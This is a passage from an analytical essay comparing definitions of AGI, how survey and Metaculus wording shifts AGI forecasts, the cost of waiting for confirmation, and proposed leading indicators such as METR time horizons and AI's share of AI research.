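| Definition | Threshold | Latest reading | Met? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | People can ask the system almost anything | True of chatbots for several years | Yes | High |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Excellent at mathematics and programming; 15.8% of freelance projects completed | Unclear | Low |
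| Mollick's definition | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost", in his judgement | Not quite | Low |
| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% | 57% (GPT-5, 2025) | Probably not | Medium |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; can't drive in all conditions | No | Medium |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 15.8% of freelance projects; little physical work | No | High |
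| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | A famous proof, found with a human mathematician | No | High |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | AI could keep going if all humans died | People still run mines, power grids and chip factories | No | Very high |
| Nadella's criterion | 10% annual growth in the developed world | 2.3% in the US, 1.1% in the euro area | No | Very high |
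| Transformed human environment | Six of eight indicators doubled or halved because of AI | World growth of 3.1%; US unemployment of 4% | No | Very high |

Competent AGI is the hardest case to judge. Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes on each, according to Business Standard. Its predecessor completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But Astra scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating workflows with several steps.

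These percentages don't show whether Astra is above or below the median skilled adult, because people might fail many of the same tasks. The freelance projects are more useful, since a professional completed every one and the best AI system on the leaderboard completed fewer than one in six. However, that leaderboard has no result for Astra or Fable 5.2. The projects are also long and often visual, so they may be harder for AI than most cognitive tasks. A reader could reasonably conclude that AGI has arrived under this definition if they think mainly of short text tasks, or that it hasn't if they think of whole projects.

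The verdict under the ten-domain definition is less certain than it would have been a year ago because the published scores are old. To qualify, though, a newer model would still need full marks for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

The verdicts in the last three rows are much more certain, because no plausible improvement in the data would turn 2.3% growth into 10%. The environmental verdict does assume that "transformed" means the transformation has already happened. Under Muehlhauser's alternative reading, AI counts once it has locked in a future transformation. Growth and employment figures can't show whether it has done so, and it might have already.

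### How wording moves forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this 69-year gap partly to deployment, since full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

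That explanation is probably wrong. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defined full automation of labor as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, researchers were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been close together.

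The gap more likely comes from what the words bring to mind. A researcher who reads "task" might picture translating a page or finding a bug, while "occupation" might suggest a nurse or an electrician. RAND's review also reports that rewording a question about the same definition can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts also change as AI progresses. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, the same two questions had produced dates of 2060 and 2164. Within a year, those dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively. Both shifts were smaller than the gap between the two questions' dates, which was 104 years before ChatGPT and 69 years after.

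Metaculus, where the public submits forecasts, has two popular questions about AGI. Each has resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether the event has happened, and a single system must meet all of that question's criteria.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Passes a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, using text, images and audio |
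| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | At least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
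| Physical work | None | Assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Median date, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecasts are four years apart, although the same website collected them from similar numbers of people. The model car requirement probably accounts for much of the difference, since robots are still clumsy and AI does well on the other requirements.

The weaker question's specific rules can also become a distraction. AI systems have been good at SAT mathematics for years, but the Loebner competition ended before ChatGPT appeared. Somebody would have to organise a comparable test and enter a system that could also play *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster who gives a date of 2028 may be predicting when someone will do this rather than when AI will be capable of passing.

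According to RAND's review, a forecasting question about AGI can't be resolved without concrete criteria, and these usually describe something narrower and easier than AGI. Forecasts on sites like Metaculus therefore tend to be earlier than those from surveys that leave the idea broad. RAND also reports that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

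The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a more demanding definition when it surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. An AGI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

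Because of the assumption in FRI's question, an expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, which is half of 80%. Her overall chance would reach 50% at a later date. Comparing FRI's 2050 with Metaculus's 2032 therefore means comparing different definitions, different kinds of median and different people.

A definition based on deployment can still produce an early date. Ajeya Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036, well before FRI's experts expect machines to outperform professionals at office work. She must therefore disagree with them about what will happen, not just about definitions. RAND's review similarly finds that definitions explain only some of the disagreement among forecasters, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different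 conclusions.

The Riemann proof is an early test of such forecasts. In 2025, FRI asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%. The proof was announced about a year later, which favours the first group. But Alpöge worked on it with Claude, so even this forecast depends on whether "AI" must solve the problem alone.

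### The cost of waiting for the world to change

An environmental definition confirms AGI late. Suppose that AI can do most office work by 2030, that employers take several years to adopt it, and that annual economic growth in the developed world reaches 10% in 2035. To exclude booms and wars, the definition might require ten years of such growth. AGI would then be confirmed in 2045, 15 years after AI could do the work. A retraining programme that began then would be too late to help someone who lost her job in 2033.

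Past technologies suggest that such delays are realistic. RAND notes that the productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. AI might spread faster, especially if capable systems help with their own deployment. Confirmation would then come sooner, but there would be less time to prepare.

Waiting for certainty is a poor rule when being unprepared costs much more than preparing. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on safeguards that would prevent $20 billion of damage if a dangerous system appeared. The safeguards are worth buying once the chance of such a system exceeds 5%, since 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion. A government that relied on an environmental definition would wait until the chance was close to 100%, and by then most of the damage might already have happened.

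The calculation assumes that the safeguards would work and that the government can estimate both costs, which it often can't. It would justify spending $15 billion on preparation only if the chance exceeded 75%. But it shows why the right time to act depends on costs and probabilities, not on when everyone can agree that AGI has arrived.

In 2024, RAND ran exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Their recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

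### Leading indicators

An environmental definition is more useful alongside leading indicators, measurements that should change before living conditions do. RAND's review proposes two triggers for rethinking plans that assume AGI is far away. One is AI that completes multi-week software projects without human help, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The evaluation group METR already measures something close to the first. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. By May 2026 its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. A working week is 40 hours, so this test can't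 show whether AI has reached RAND's trigger. Showing that would require building and maintaining much longer tasks.

RAND considers the share of AI research that AI performs to be the indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. AI companies are in the best position to measure this share, but they may be reluctant to share the results with competitors and regulators. They would also have to agree on what counts as half of the research. If AI wrote 90% of a company's code while people still chose every experiment, the company could report AI's share as 90% or much lower.

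OpenAI has proposed a measure that would be available even earlier. Mowshowitz reports that the company published the improvement in its models' "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same. Researchers can calculate perplexity during a model's first stage of training, long before anyone uses the model at work. But they can't tell from a better score which new abilities a model will have, or whether any of them is dangerous.

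Other indicators would give early signs of changes at work. The Remote Labor Index could show that AI can complete most freelance projects before clients start using it for that work. Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI could fall before total employment does, because companies can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Asking people what they expect is less reliable. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a 0.5% increase.

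The most useful warning of self-sufficiency might come from the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab already tracks. Unlike a time horizon, this share could stay flat until late in the process.

Each of these indicators can give a false alarm or miss a real change, so it is safer to use several that fail for different reasons. A government could start preparing when any two of three indicators crossed preset levels, such as a time horizon of one month, AI doing 50% of AI research, and AI completing 50% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Requiring two would prevent a single faulty test from triggering an expensive response. It would not help much if all three shared a weakness, such as relying on tasks that are much tidier than real work.

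RAND finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which is less time than many laws take to pass. So legislators would do better to name an independent body that can replace the tests than to write specific tests into law. The same body could keep statistics on living conditions and check years later whether its warnings came true. If the indicators crossed their thresholds in 2029 but daily life was much the same in 2045, the body would have good evidence that the thresholds were too low or that something other than capability was limiting AI's effects.
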